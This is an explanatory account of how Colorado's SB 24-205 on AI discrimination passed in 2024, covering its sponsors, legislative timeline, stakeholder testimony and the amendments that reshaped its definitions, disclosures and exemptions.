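# How Colorado's SB 24-205 on artificial intelligence passed in 2024: Robert Rodriguez, Brianna Titone and Manny Rutinel

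## The bill, its three sponsors and its 28 days in the legislature

Senate Bill 24-205, the Colorado AI Act, was a law on discrimination by artificial intelligence. It put duties on businesses that build or use AI systems for deciding who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. Senator Robert Rodriguez introduced it on 10 April 2024, and Representatives Brianna Titone and Manny Rutinel carried it in the House. The legislature gave it final approval 28 days later, on 8 May, the last day of the session. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May. All four are Democrats. The sponsors' joint press release, Manny for Colorado's *Colorado Passes First-in-the-Nation Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Law* (2024), presented it as the most far-reaching AI legislation in the country.

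### A loan application under the bill

Suppose a Colorado resident applies for a loan from an online lender that is not a bank. The lender runs the application through another company's software, which produces a score, and a loan officer looks at the score before deciding.

Under the bill, the software company is a developer, a business that builds or substantially modifies an AI system. The lender is a deployer, a business that uses a high-risk system. Whether to lend, and at what price, is a consequential decision, one that materially affects a person's access to something important or its terms. Lending was on the list of such decisions from the first draft of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205*, along with jobs, education, housing, insurance, health care and legal services.

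The scoring software is a high-risk system if it makes a consequential decision or is a "substantial factor" in making one, so the loan officer's involvement does not exempt it. The text that went to the House floor, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), defined a substantial factor as something an AI system generates that assists in the decision and can alter the outcome. A credit score on the officer's screen easily meets that definition. Spreadsheets, calculators and databases were exempt unless they made the decision or were a substantial factor in it.

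The bill addressed algorithmic discrimination, which it defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact, based on a protected trait, that results from the use of an AI system. The traits included race, sex, age, disability, genetic information and limited proficiency in English. Because the definition includes impact, nobody at the lender or the software company in the loan example has to intend to discriminate. The definition applies if the score leads the lender to reject far more applicants of one race and existing law forbids that result.

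Each company had to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of this, but did not have to guarantee that it would never happen. A company that took certain steps earned a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, which meant that a court would assume it had been careful unless the state showed otherwise. The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarizes those steps as they stood in the signed act.

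The software company mostly had to disclose information. It had to describe the system to the lender, supply what the lender needed for its own review, and publish a summary of its high-risk systems and how it managed their risks. If it learned that the system had caused or probably caused discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and the deployers it knew of.

The lender had more duties. It needed a risk management program and an impact assessment, meaning a written review of the system's purpose, data, performance and discrimination risks. It had to check each system every year. It also had to tell the applicant that the software was a factor in the decision, let the applicant correct wrong personal data, and offer an appeal against a refusal, with a human reviewer if technically feasible. It too had to publish a summary and report any discrimination it found to the attorney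 general, who alone could enforce the act.

The lender in the example is not a bank because a bank or credit union counted as fully compliant if its regulators already examined it under rules on high-risk systems that met the act's criteria. One duty applied well beyond lending and hiring, requiring businesses whose AI systems were meant to interact with consumers to make sure those consumers knew they were dealing with an AI system. The April draft also placed duties on makers of general-purpose models and of synthetic content, but legislators dropped those duties before passage.

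### Maroney's group and the Connecticut bill

Much of this vocabulary came from outside Colorado. In May 2023 James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, told a reporter that he planned to convene legislators from several states to work on AI. The first cohort had more than 60 lawmakers, according to Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*. By that October, about 90 legislators and staff members from roughly 30 states were meeting every two weeks, Axios (2023) reported. They wanted a bill template, with common definitions, that any state could start from.

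The Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, facilitated the meetings. The members expected that Congress would not act first. According to Bloomberg Law's *Connecticut Lawmaker Gains Prominence as States Grapple With AI* (2024), they also wanted to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Technology companies had warned that a patchwork would be a heavy burden.

Maroney's own bill, Connecticut's Senate Bill 2, drew on the group's work. So did SB 205, which "sprang from" the group, according to *Legislators give first nod to precedent-setting artificial intelligence regulation bill* (2024), an article from the Colorado business news site The Sum & Substance. The Colorado Sun reported that Rodriguez told senators he had worked with colleagues in Connecticut on uniform language so that each state would not invent its own approach.

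The Colorado text followed Connecticut's SB 2, which legislators there were still revising in April. On 24 April, two weeks after introducing SB 205, Rodriguez brought the Senate Judiciary Committee a strike-below amendment, which replaces all of a bill's text below the enacting clause, to incorporate their changes. The Connecticut Senate passed SB 2 that night. The bill died on 7 May without a vote in the Connecticut House, after Governor Ned Lamont threatened to veto it, according to Pluribus News' *Connecticut AI regulation bill crumbles amid Gov's veto threat* and CBIA's *Sweeping Artificial Intelligence Bill Stalls in House* (2024).

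The Colorado House gave SB 205 its second reading that evening. The bill's sponsors entered the last day of the session with wording meant to match a law that another state was not going to pass.

### Rodriguez, Titone and Rutinel

Rodriguez represented Denver and was the Senate majority leader. Voters elected him in 2018 and re-elected him in 2022, according to Mayer Brown's *A Conversation With Senator Rodriguez About Colorado's Landmark AI Law* (2024), and he had earlier chaired the Business, Labor and Technology Committee. His best-known work on technology was the Colorado Privacy Act of 2021, which made Colorado the third state with a general consumer privacy law. That law took three years, including one for rulemaking by the attorney general's office, and Rodriguez cited it to the committee as the precedent for SB 205. In the 2024 session he was also a Senate sponsor of a bill on broadband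 grants.

The Senate majority leader has some procedural power. A Colorado legislator may ordinarily introduce only five bills a session, but in the Senate a three-member Committee on Delayed Bills can allow more. Colorado Senate Republicans' *Are there Too Many Bills?* explains that the majority leader holds one of the three seats and that two votes are enough. This general rule is not evidence that SB 205 needed the committee's permission.

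Titone had two other technology bills in the same session. She and Representative Woodrow sponsored HB24-1121, a right-to-repair bill aimed at manufacturers of digital electronics. The other, HB24-1468, became a companion to SB 205. It would originally have enlarged a facial recognition task force, created by a 2022 law, from 15 members to 17, adding expertise in generative AI and related fields. It narrowly passed a House committee, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado legislation to expand size, scope of facial recognition task force* (2024). On the House floor, Titone offered an amendment that included a seat for a group representing people who had experienced discrimination by AI and facial recognition.

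In the Senate, Senator Hansen drew up the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Floor Amendment*, which replaced the whole text of HB24-1468 with an artificial intelligence impact task force. The task force would recommend protections for consumers and workers, starting with the definitions of key terms, and would exist only if SB 205 became law. The Senate passed HB24-1468 on 8 May, the day it gave SB 205 its final approval, and Polis signed it on 6 June. The task force had 26 seats, according to Plural Policy's *Artificial Intelligence & Biometric Technologies* (2024). The three sponsors of SB 205 thus also sponsored the act creating a body to reconsider that law's terms, with Titone as lead sponsor and Rutinel and Rodriguez as co-sponsors.

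Rutinel had less of a record on technology. His closest bill to the subject in the 2024 session was SB24-141, on out-of-state health workers who treat Colorado patients by telehealth, which he sponsored in the House with Representative Bradfield. But he sat on the committee that heard SB 205. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB24-205* (2024) shows that he presented the bill with Titone on 4 May, then moved both amendments and the motion that sent it to the floor. Titone explained one of the amendments and Rutinel the other.

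Titone and Rutinel were not yet sponsors when the bill was introduced. The introduced text lists "(None)" under House sponsorship, and on 24 April The Colorado Sun still described Rodriguez as the sole sponsor. The Senate's calendar for 2 May, reproduced by Colorado Capitol Watch (2024), still listed "(None)", as did the version of the bill printed after that day's debate (Colorado General Assembly, *Senate Bill 24-205*, 2024).

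Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Joint Rules* (2024), a bill must have a prime sponsor in the second chamber before it passes third reading in the first. The Senate held that vote on 3 May, so the bill formally gained a House sponsor on 2 or 3 May. The rule requires only one, but Titone and Rutinel were both presenting the bill by the evening of 4 May, so they probably signed on together. They may have been helping informally before then. Titone, like Rodriguez and Maroney, signed an open letter from members of the multistate group, IAPP's *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*, so she had at least some connection with them.

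### From committee to signature

A Colorado bill goes first to a committee, which hears witnesses and votes on amendments. These amendments are only recommendations until the full chamber adopts them on second reading, a floor debate in which the chamber sits as the Committee of the Whole. Third reading is the recorded final vote, and passage takes 18 votes in the Senate and 33 in the House. The second chamber then repeats these steps. If it changes the bill, the first chamber votes on whether to accept the changes (concurrence) and then on the bill as changed (repassage).

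Colorado's constitution requires a bill's second and third readings to fall on different days, a rule that matters late in a session. Julie Pelegrin explains in a guide to third reading on the legislature's staff blog that a bill therefore needs at least three days to get through both chambers, and that it is dead if it hasn't passed second reading in its first chamber by the end of the 118th day. In 2024 the 118th day was 6 May, and SB 205 passed second reading in the Senate four days before that.

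The Colorado General Assembly's history of the bill gives the following dates.

| Date (2024) | Step |
|---|---|
| Wed 10 April | Rodriguez introduces the bill; it goes to the Senate Judiciary Committee |
| Wed 24 April | The committee adopts the strike-below amendment and sends the bill to the floor |
| Mon 29 April | The Senate puts off second reading to 30 April |
| Tue 30 April | The Senate puts it off again, to 1 May |
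| Wed 1 May | The Senate puts it off a third time, to 2 May |
| Thu 2 May | The Senate amends the bill and passes it on second reading |
| Fri 3 May | The Senate amends it again and passes it on third reading; the House assigns it to the State, Civic, Military, and Veterans Affairs Committee |
| Sat 4 May | The House committee adopts two amendments and sends the bill to the floor |
| Tue 7 May | The House amends the bill and passes it on second reading |
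| Wed 8 May | The House amends it once more and passes it on third reading; the Senate concurs and repasses it; the session ends |
| Mon 13 May | The presiding officers sign the bill and it goes to the governor |
| Fri 17 May | Polis signs it |

The Senate did not change the bill on the three days when it postponed debate. Its calendar was crowded that week. On 2 May, SB 205 was on the second-reading list with bills on medical malpractice damages, accessory dwelling units and liability insurance for gun owners.

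The bill spent 23 of the 28 days between introduction and final passage in the Senate, which left five for the House. The House committee took up the bill at 6:12 on a Saturday evening, heard 17 witnesses, adopted two amendments and voted at 7:55. The next recorded step was second reading on 7 May, the last day that still left time for a separate third reading.

The House could still make substantial amendments on third reading, under a rule that the Denver Gazette (2024) described that spring as new. Previously, members could make only technical amendments at that stage. The House amended SB 205 on third reading on 8 May, and the Senate had the rest of that day to accept the changes or lose the bill.

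## What supporters, critics and state officials asked for

Of the 17 witnesses at the House hearing on 4 May, only one supported SB 205. Eleven asked for amendments, four opposed the bill and one was neutral, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, which records their positions but not their arguments. Two of the opponents represented labor organizations, one represented the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce, and one spoke as a private citizen.

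The Senate Judiciary hearing on 24 April is more fully documented, and several organizations also submitted written testimony. Most critics there accepted that Colorado should regulate AI in some form, but they disagreed with the sponsors, and with each other, about how much and how soon.

### Rodriguez, Titone and Rutinel

Rodriguez told the senators that the bill would require companies to notify consumers, assess the risks of their tools, and report any problem that led to discrimination. He called this a "chassis" for common-sense regulation, The Sum & Substance reported, and said AI companies should already be doing these things. Westword's *Colorado Legislators Advance Bill to Require Labels for AI-Generated Content* gives his two examples of harm. UnitedHealth had allegedly used an AI system with a 90 percent error rate to deny patients care, and the tutoring company iTutorGroup had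 programmed its recruitment software to reject older applicants.

He saw delay as the main danger. Axios' *Colorado lawmakers target AI, social media and online data* (2024) quotes him telling reporters before the hearing that each year of waiting left AI more ingrained and "harder to control and understand." He told the committee that Congress had not acted, although Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk had both called for federal rules.

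When critics said the bill was unfinished, Rodriguez cited the state's privacy law. According to The Colorado Sun, he told the committee that people had said the privacy bill went too far and also that it didn't go far enough. Legislators passed it and left the details to rulemaking. SB 205 could follow the same path, because its main duties would not start until October 2025 and the legislature would meet again before then. When the Senate passed SB 205, he still called it "just a first step," according to the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Rodriguez’s Bill to Establish Standards for Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

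Titone and Rutinel gave their reasons in the sponsors' joint release of 4 June, which Manny for Colorado published after Polis had signed the bill. Titone argued, partly on commercial grounds, that high standards would build trust and reduce the damage that badly made systems do to the whole industry. Rutinel argued on civil rights grounds, saying he wanted to protect workers, tenants and other consumers, and to stop "hidden and powerful algorithms" from carrying the racism, sexism and ableism of the past into the future. Both were celebrating a finished law, so their statements are weaker evidence of what they told the House in May.

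The sponsors had few allies at the Senate hearing. Several high school students testified for the bill, which surprised Rodriguez. One of them, Benjapon Frankel, responded to the argument about innovation by saying that it meant little when concentrated in a few hands, "held behind opaque curtains," according to The Gazette's *Colorado small businesses express worry about bill seeking to combat ‘algorithmic discrimination’*. Another, Shourya Hooda, valued the notices to consumers and thought the bill would stop reckless developers without hurting careful ones. Beth Rudden, chief executive of the Colorado company Bast AI, said that a wary public would trust AI more if its makers had to answer for it. Consumer Reports registered in support of the bill on 1 May.

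### Business groups and founders

Two days before the Senate hearing, 63 lobbyists and firms were following the bill for 48 companies and organizations. Axios found that the vast majority opposed it or wanted changes. The Denver Metro Chamber and the Consumer Technology Association registered as opponents, while Google, Microsoft and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce registered to seek amendments, according to lobbyist registrations on the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy.

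BSA (2024), a trade association whose members include Microsoft, Salesforce and Workday, accepted much of the bill. It said the sections on high-risk systems created "a strong foundation," and it endorsed impact assessments. But it wanted to remove cost and terms from the definition of a consequential decision, so that the definition covered only eligibility decisions that determined whether someone got a service. With that change, the bill would probably not have covered a lender that used AI only to set the interest rate for a borrower it had already approved.

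BSA also asked legislators to delete the duty to report discrimination, arguing that one customer's misuse of a system is little evidence of how others use it. It wanted to remove the section on general-purpose models because that section singled out a type of technology rather than a risky use.

Other critics thought the definitions were too loose to comply with. The April draft defined algorithmic discrimination as any condition in which an AI system "materially increases the risk" of unlawful treatment or impact. In notes attached to the Denver Metro Chamber's testimony, *SB24-205 Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence*, Modugno (2024) objected that the potential for discrimination was enough to meet this definition, even if none occurred. The Consumer Technology Association complained that the meaning of "reasonable care" would keep changing because good practice in the field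 changes so fast.

An unsigned set of notes in the committee's file of written testimony went through the bill clause by clause. The draft defined an AI system as a machine that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, and the author pointed out that a toaster does this when someone turns the knob to "dark." The author conceded that no attorney general would pursue toaster makers, but said courts tend to read broad wording broadly. Many AI products also have a temperature setting, which controls how much the output varies. Anyone can change it in seconds, and doing so can greatly alter the system's behavior. As a more practical example, the author asked whether an office worker who changed this setting had "substantially modified" the system and taken on a developer's duties.

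Rodriguez replied that the bill was a framework that could adapt as the technology changed, and that the attorney general would settle the details through rulemaking. Some of the companies disliked that answer as much as they disliked the definitions. BSA asked for clear requirements in the statute so that the state would not need broad rulemaking.

More than 100 people in Colorado's technology industry signed a letter to Rodriguez opposing the bill, and the founders among them talked mostly about cost. Kelly Kinnebrew's company, Minerva, makes software that listens to conversations and coaches the user. She said in Denver7's *Colorado lawmakers consider bill to regulate artificial intelligence* that the reporting would be onerous for a startup, though perhaps not for Google or Apple, and that Minerva might leave the state. She also feared that disclosing her training data would give away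 her advantage over competitors. Jon Nordmark of Iterate.AI expected to lay off software developers to pay lawyers.

Eli Wood, founder of the software company Black Flag Design, said the bill could penalize his company for bias that someone else had put into a model it used, The Gazette reported. His company built on open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt.

Logan Cerkovnik of Thumper AI, which had released its own open-source model, called the bill a de facto ban on releasing such models. In written testimony, he said that training a large model from scratch costs up to $300 million, while fine-tuning one, or adapting it with extra training, costs between $5 and $10,000. The draft could treat people who did either as developers. He suggested exempting companies with less than $25 million in revenue or fewer than 50 employees from the rules on generative AI, which produces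 text or images.

Rodriguez dismissed the complaints about disclosure. "Technology will always be biased," he said at a press briefing. "Do the right thing. Fix it and report it." At the hearing he said people should worry when companies objected to such basic principles. His position addresses Kinnebrew's objection directly, because he thought consumers' interest in disclosure outweighed the burden. It addresses Wood's situation less well, because Wood could not easily fix or document a model that another company had trained.

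The April draft also required companies to mark AI-generated content as synthetic. Kyle Shannon, who runs the video company Storyvine, asked whether the rule would apply to a passage in which AI had finished one sentence. The draft exempted standard editing help, but Shannon thought small businesses would stop using AI if they had to think about every output.

### The case for relying on existing law

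Some critics argued that the whole approach was wrong. Mike Boucher, founder of Santa Technologies, told the senators that the bill regulated a means of doing harm rather than the harm itself. He said Taylor Swift would be just as upset by a doctored image made with ordinary photo-editing software as by a fake pornographic one made with AI.

Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology industry association, agreed that discrimination in health care, jobs and housing was a serious problem. But it said it was not always possible to tell whether a biased result came from the training data, the person who approved the decision, or something else. It asked legislators to strengthen civil rights law for everyone, online and offline. TechNet, a lobbying group for technology executives, listed federal agencies that could already act, including the Food and Drug Administration on medical software and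 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau on financial products.

These critics were right that the bill outlawed little that was new, because its definition of algorithmic discrimination covered only treatment or impact that was already unlawful. Supporters answered that existing law is hard to use against a system nobody can see. Rodriguez told the committee that as AI evolved, fewer people knew they were "touching it," according to News From The States' *Colorado lawmakers consider landmark artificial intelligence regulations*. His iTutorGroup example fits both arguments, because employers could not lawfully turn people away for being too old, with or without software, but an applicant screened out by a program would have had little way of knowing why.

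Senator Kevin Van Winkle, a Republican from Highlands Ranch, said that passing the bill with 13 days left in the session might be "a big lift" when many laws already made discrimination illegal. He said the hearing had shown problems in the definitions alone. Modugno added that Connecticut's long consultation on its bill could not replace one in Colorado, where technology was a much bigger part of the economy.

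The link with Connecticut also made the bill harder to follow. Sixteen groups, including TechNet and the Colorado Hospital Association, wrote to Polis a week after he signed the bill. In AFSA's *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024), they said people in Colorado often had to watch Connecticut's amendments to learn what would appear in their own bill a week or two later. They acknowledged the sponsors had made some improvements, but said most of their concerns remained.

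On timing, Rodriguez said legislators would have another year to fix any remaining conflicts. That was true, but companies would have to start preparing for October 2025 without knowing what the fixes would be.

### Labor and civil liberties groups

Kjersten Forseth, a lobbyist for the Colorado AFL-CIO, the state's federation of labor unions, opposed the bill because she thought it did too little. She told the Senate committee that it relied on companies to report themselves, and she called self-regulation in the name of innovation "a cloak with a dagger hidden in it." She also said the bill's definitions were too open to enforce and objected to the rebuttable presumption in companies' favor.

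Bedayn, Haigh and colleagues (2024) explained in *First state attempts to regulate AI have mile-wide self-reporting loopholes* that companies would not routinely send their impact assessments to the government, and that no public or independent body would test the systems for bias. Companies would have to tell the attorney general only if they found discrimination, so a company that did a shallow assessment would find less to report. Rodriguez offered "fix it and report it" as accountability, but Forseth saw this self-reporting as the central weakness.

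The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit, made this side's most detailed case in written testimony to the Senate committee. It focused on the phrase "substantial factor," which the Consumer Technology Association thought covered too many systems. The center thought the phrase would let almost any company avoid the bill's requirements. A vendor could state in its marketing that its tool was not meant to be a primary factor in any decision, and an employer could have a person rubber-stamp the tool's recommendations. An employer that decided the bill did not apply would not have to tell applicants that the tool existed, so nobody would be able to challenge the employer's conclusion that it was exempt.

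The center had some evidence for this worry. New York City's law on AI in hiring had a similar limit, and researchers from Cornell University, Consumer Reports and the research institute Data & Society had found that few companies were carrying out the audits or making the disclosures it required. The center asked Colorado to cover any use of AI that could alter the outcome of a consequential decision.

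It also feared that the bill would weaken civil rights law. A company that discriminates can ordinarily be liable whether or not it was careful, but SB 205 asked only for reasonable care and then presumed it. The center proposed several changes:

- an explanation of each decision within 14 days, and a ban on tools whose decisions a company could not explain;
- impact assessments by outside auditors with no ties to the company in the previous five years;
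- assessments that also looked for other harms, such as violations of wage, safety and union-organizing law;
- a right for consumers and workers to sue.

Cerkovnik, from the startup side, agreed that the draft had loopholes. It exempted systems that performed a "narrow procedural task," and he thought an employer could claim that exemption for software that summarized résumés in a biased way, even if the hiring manager read only the summaries.

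The two sides disagreed about the right to sue. BSA praised the bill for leaving enforcement to public officials, which it said would keep enforcement consistent. Workday made a similar argument about a California bill, and said private suits would leave technical questions to judges who were not experts. Sorelle Friedler, who studies AI bias at Haverford College, told Bedayn and colleagues that suing is generally how Americans assert their rights. The center objected that the attorney general and district attorneys were understaffed and had much else to do.

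There is less detail on what other groups wanted. Alejandra Beatty, representing the Alphabet Workers Union and the Boulder Area Labor Council, opposed the bill in the House, but the hearing summary doesn't include her reasons. The ACLU of Colorado asked for amendments at both hearings. It later joined the AFL-CIO and others in a public interest coalition. In its slides, *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205)*, the coalition praised the enacted law for its broad coverage, direct notice to consumers and impact assessments. The ACLU may have asked for different things in the spring.

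Rodriguez came closest to answering this side when he said that people had attacked the privacy bill from both directions. SB 205 was also attacked from both directions, but that does not show that its text was balanced, because a legislator could have granted both sides' requests. Founders wanted fewer companies to have duties, and unions wanted someone other than the company to check that it had met them.

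The AFL-CIO was the first to change its position. According to FastDemocracy, it registered as an opponent on 12 April and as seeking amendments on 4 May, the day Forseth testified against the bill in the House. By 6 May it was only monitoring the bill. In the sponsors' release a month later, Forseth praised the law for promoting "equity and transparency" at work.

### The governor's technology office and the attorney general

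Michael McReynolds spoke for the Governor's Office of Information Technology, which runs the state's technology policy under Polis. He accepted the goal of protecting consumers but doubted that the bill's measures were feasible or effective. He expected federal rules to follow President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, and worried that Colorado could get "too far ahead or sideways" of them.

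His office offered to support a task force to write a bill, with members from industry and other groups the law would affect. Loren Furman, president of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, also suggested a task force, as did the founders in their letter to Rodriguez. The founders wanted it to include data ethics researchers, consumer advocates and local business leaders.

Rodriguez said the long rulemaking period would serve the same purpose as a task force without delaying the law. But rulemaking can clarify the duties in a statute and cannot remove them, whereas a task force could have recommended a much narrower law or no law at all. Both McReynolds and Rodriguez cited the privacy law as a precedent, McReynolds for consulting people before writing a bill and Rodriguez for passing a bill and refining it afterward.

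Polis took no public position at this stage. His spokeswoman, Shelby Wieman, told The Colorado Sun that the state needed to be thoughtful about any regulation and that the governor's office would monitor the bill. McReynolds was still asking for amendments when he testified in the House on 4 May.

The attorney general's office, which would write the rules and enforce them, asked the Senate committee for amendments. Its position had changed by the House hearing, where Jeff Riester of the Department of Law, which the attorney general heads, testified as neutral. In June, Attorney General Phil Weiser praised the law in the sponsors' press release.

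The amendments still had to address five disputes. The parties disagreed over which systems and decisions the bill should cover, and whether it should cover general-purpose models at all. Founders wanted exemptions for small companies, while the Center for Democracy & Technology wanted fewer exemptions for everyone. The third dispute was over what companies should have to disclose to customers, the public and the state. The fourth was over who could sue to enforce the law and how much benefit of the doubt a company should get. The last was over whether Colorado should pass a law before settling the other four.

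## How the amendments settled the main disputes

Legislators adopted nine amendments to SB 205, listed by stage and date on the bill-tracking site LegiScan (*Bill Texts*, 2024). L.001 and L.003 each replaced the bill's whole text. Most of the signed act's wording comes from L.003, which Rodriguez offered on the Senate floor.

| Amendment | Stage (2024) | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| L.001 | Senate Judiciary Committee, 24 April | Widened "high-risk" and "substantial factor"; added an appeal |
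| L.003 | Senate second reading, 2 May | Dropped general-purpose models and synthetic content; added most exemptions |
| L.005 | Senate third reading, 3 May | Removed a hurdle to appeals |
| L.006 | House committee, 4 May | Narrowed the grounds for withholding information |
| L.007 | House committee, 4 May | Rewrote the exemption for insurers |
| L.010, L.011, L.013 | House second reading, 7 May | With L.014, added disclosures by developers and relief for small deployers |
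| L.014 | House third reading, 8 May | See the row above |

The four House floor amendments together account for every difference between the version the House committee sent to the floor and the signed act.

### General-purpose models and synthetic content

The bill introduced in the Colorado General Assembly would have placed duties on makers of general-purpose models whether or not anyone used their models for consequential decisions. From January 2026, they would have had to document how they trained and tested each model, adopt a copyright policy, publish a detailed summary of the training content and give design specifications to businesses that built on the model.

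A separate part required developers to mark AI-made audio, images and video, and required deployers to tell consumers that what they were seeing or reading was artificial.

L.001, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2024), kept both parts but dropped the design specifications and the deployers' duty to tell consumers. The remaining duty to mark content did not apply to content that was only text, which would have addressed Kyle Shannon's concern.

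Both versions excused developers from the documentation duties if they released a model and its parameters under an open-source license. This weakens Logan Cerkovnik's claim that the bill banned such releases. But these developers still had to mark synthetic content, and a developer can hardly guarantee the marking once anyone can download and alter the model.

L.003 deleted both parts on 2 May, so the bill that reached the House did not contain them. This is easy to miss because the Colorado General Assembly printed the House committee's version with a summary of the bill as introduced, including both parts.

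The amendments deleted the section on general-purpose models, as BSA had asked. Smaller companies that build on somebody else's model therefore lost a right to documentation that would have helped them judge the model's limits.

The amendments kept the duty to tell consumers when they are dealing with an AI system, but changed which systems it covered. L.001 limited it to high-risk systems, and L.003 extended it again to any AI system meant to interact with consumers.

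### Which systems and decisions the bill covered

While L.003 took whole technologies out of the bill, the definition of a high-risk system grew. L.001 made most of that change.

| | Introduced bill | L.001 | Signed act |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk system | One that a company specifically developed and marketed, or substantially modified, to make a consequential decision or be a substantial factor in one | One that, when in use, makes such a decision or is a substantial factor in it | Same as L.001 |
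| Substantial factor | AI output that is "a key factor" in a human's decision-making | A factor that assists in the decision and can alter its outcome | Same as L.001, but an AI system must generate the factor |
| Excluded tasks | Narrow procedural tasks; improving finished human work; detecting patterns in past decisions; preparatory tasks | The same, without preparatory tasks | Narrow procedural tasks; detecting patterns in past decisions |

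The introduced bill defined a high-risk system by what the vendor had built and advertised it to do. If an employer used a general scoring tool unmodified to choose whom to hire, the tool was arguably not high-risk, because nobody had marketed it for hiring. Amendment L.001 based the definition on how a business used the system instead. It also replaced "a key factor" with anything that could alter the outcome, the standard the Center for Democracy & Technology wanted.

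L.003 added that any AI-generated content, prediction or recommendation counts if someone uses it "as a basis" for the decision, even if it is not the main basis.

The list of consequential decisions shrank at the same time. The introduced bill included criminal justice remedies and essential goods and services. L.001 specified that the first covered sentencing, parole and similar decisions, and the second covered utilities such as electricity, water and internet access. L.003 deleted both entries. It kept the cost and terms of a service in the definition, although BSA had asked to limit the bill to decisions about eligibility.

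L.003 also expanded the list of exempt technologies to include cybersecurity tools, AI-enabled video games, fraud detection without facial recognition, and chatbots whose usage policy forbids discriminatory or harmful content. L.006 then narrowed the chatbot exemption to systems that communicate with consumers. The list exempts only systems that play no substantial part in a consequential decision, which are not high-risk anyway, so it has a limited effect.

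Businesses did win three narrower definitions:

- **Algorithmic discrimination.** L.001 and L.003 both kept the phrase "materially increases the risk," which Modugno had criticized. Either L.005 or L.007 replaced it with "results in," so that a mere potential for unlawful treatment no longer met the definition.
- **Substantial modification.** The introduced bill made a company a developer if it changed a high-risk system in a way that even "potentially" created a new risk of discrimination. L.001 required a new risk that was reasonably foreseeable. An office worker who adjusted a temperature setting would rarely create one.
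- **A developer's duty of care.** L.003 limited this to risks from a system's "intended and contracted uses." A vendor would not answer under it for a customer who put the product to some other purpose.

### What companies had to tell consumers and the state

Under the introduced bill, a deployer had to tell people that it used a high-risk system and describe the system in plain language. Someone who then lost a job or a loan had no right to an explanation, a correction or an appeal.

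L.001 had the most extensive explanation requirements. The notice had to cover the personal characteristics the system measured, why they were relevant, the key parameters that affected its output, and the results of the latest impact assessment. L.001 also created the right to appeal to a human reviewer.

L.003 cut the notice back to a short description and reserved the detail for people who had received an adverse decision. The Colorado General Assembly's text entitled them to know the principal reasons for the decision, how much the AI system had contributed, and what data it had processed. They could also correct wrong personal data. Consumers therefore lost the general right to see impact assessment results, but an explanation of their own case is probably more useful to most rejected applicants.

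But L.003 also weakened the appeal. To get human review, a consumer had to use the company's own statement to demonstrate a material error or omission. L.005 almost certainly deleted this condition the next day, since the page and line numbers in L.006 fit only a text without it. The signed act does not include the condition, though a company may refuse an appeal that is not in the consumer's best interest, for example when delay would endanger someone's life.

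A smaller change, by contrast, gave consumers less information. L.003 entitled the consumer to know "the data" the system had processed, but L.005 or L.007 changed this to "the type of data." Someone who learns only that the system used her employment history will find it harder to spot an error in it.

Amendments narrowed the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general, then partly widened it. The introduced bill required a report if a system had caused discrimination or was reasonably likely to have done so. L.001 required one only if the system had caused discrimination. L.003 restored "reasonably likely" for developers who discovered the problem through their own testing, but deployers still had to report only discrimination that had occurred. BSA had wanted to delete the duty on developers, which ended up stricter than the duty on deployers.

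L.003 also let the attorney general demand a company's impact assessments and other records at any time. Earlier versions allowed this only if the records were relevant to an investigation. The change partly answered the complaint that the bill relied on companies to report themselves, because the state could now check a company that had reported nothing. Colorado's open records law did not apply to the records the state collected. L.006 gave companies 90 days to comply with a demand.

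The most important change in L.006, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Committee of Reference Amendment* (2024), narrowed what companies could keep secret. The bill had let a company withhold trade secrets and any "other confidential or proprietary information." Since companies can label almost anything confidential, this could have let them avoid the disclosure duties. L.006 replaced the phrase with information that state or federal law protects from disclosure. A deployer that withheld something also had to tell the consumer and explain the basis. Kelly Kinnebrew, who feared giving away her training data, could still protect a real trade secret, and developers could withhold information if disclosing it would put their security at risk.

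On the House floor, legislators added to developers' duties. Earlier versions mentioned only intended uses, but the signed act requires developers to describe reasonably foreseeable uses and known harmful ones. They must also explain how a system should not be used and give deployers anything else they need to meet their own duties.

### Exemptions for regulated industries and small deployers

The introduced bill exempted only one kind of regulated product, AI systems that the Food and Drug Administration had approved and that complied with all applicable federal law. Amendment L.001 added systems approved by the federal office for health information technology, but required the company to maintain a governance policy.

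L.003 turned this into a much broader exemption. It covered any system that a federal agency had approved, cleared or certified, or that merely complied with a federal agency's standards, even if those standards did not concern discrimination. L.006 closed much of that gap by requiring the standards to be at least substantially equivalent to the bill's own requirements. It did not apply the same test to approved systems, so a medical AI system with federal clearance stayed exempt even if the agency had never examined it for bias.

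The House floor amendments extended the exemption to systems developed or approved by entities that the Federal Housing Finance Agency regulates, such as the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. A lender using underwriting software built by either company would apparently have no duties to the applicant under the act in relation to that software.

L.003 introduced separate clauses for insurers and banks, which ended up quite different. At first, an insurer had to maintain a written AI program under the insurance commissioner's rules, which had to be as strict as SB 205. L.007 dropped both conditions. Under its wording, an insurer or a developer that supplies insurers complies fully with SB 205 if it is subject to an existing state law on insurers' use of consumer data and algorithms.

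Banks remained subject to the stricter test. Their regulators' rules must be substantially equivalent to the act, and must at least require banks to audit regularly for compliance with anti-discrimination law and to reduce any discrimination they find.

Some health care providers received an exemption for AI recommendations that a provider must take action to implement, but only if they "are not considered to be high risk." Because nearly all of the act's duties concern high-risk systems, the exemption frees these providers from very little.

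The only allowance for small companies in the introduced bill and L.001 was that a risk management program should be reasonable for the deployer's size. L.003 excused deployers with fewer than 50 full-time equivalent employees from the program and from impact assessments, on several conditions. The House floor amendments also excused them from the public website statement. This probably corrected a drafting error, because L.003 had excused small deployers from "this subsection (6)," which was the subsection that granted the exemption.

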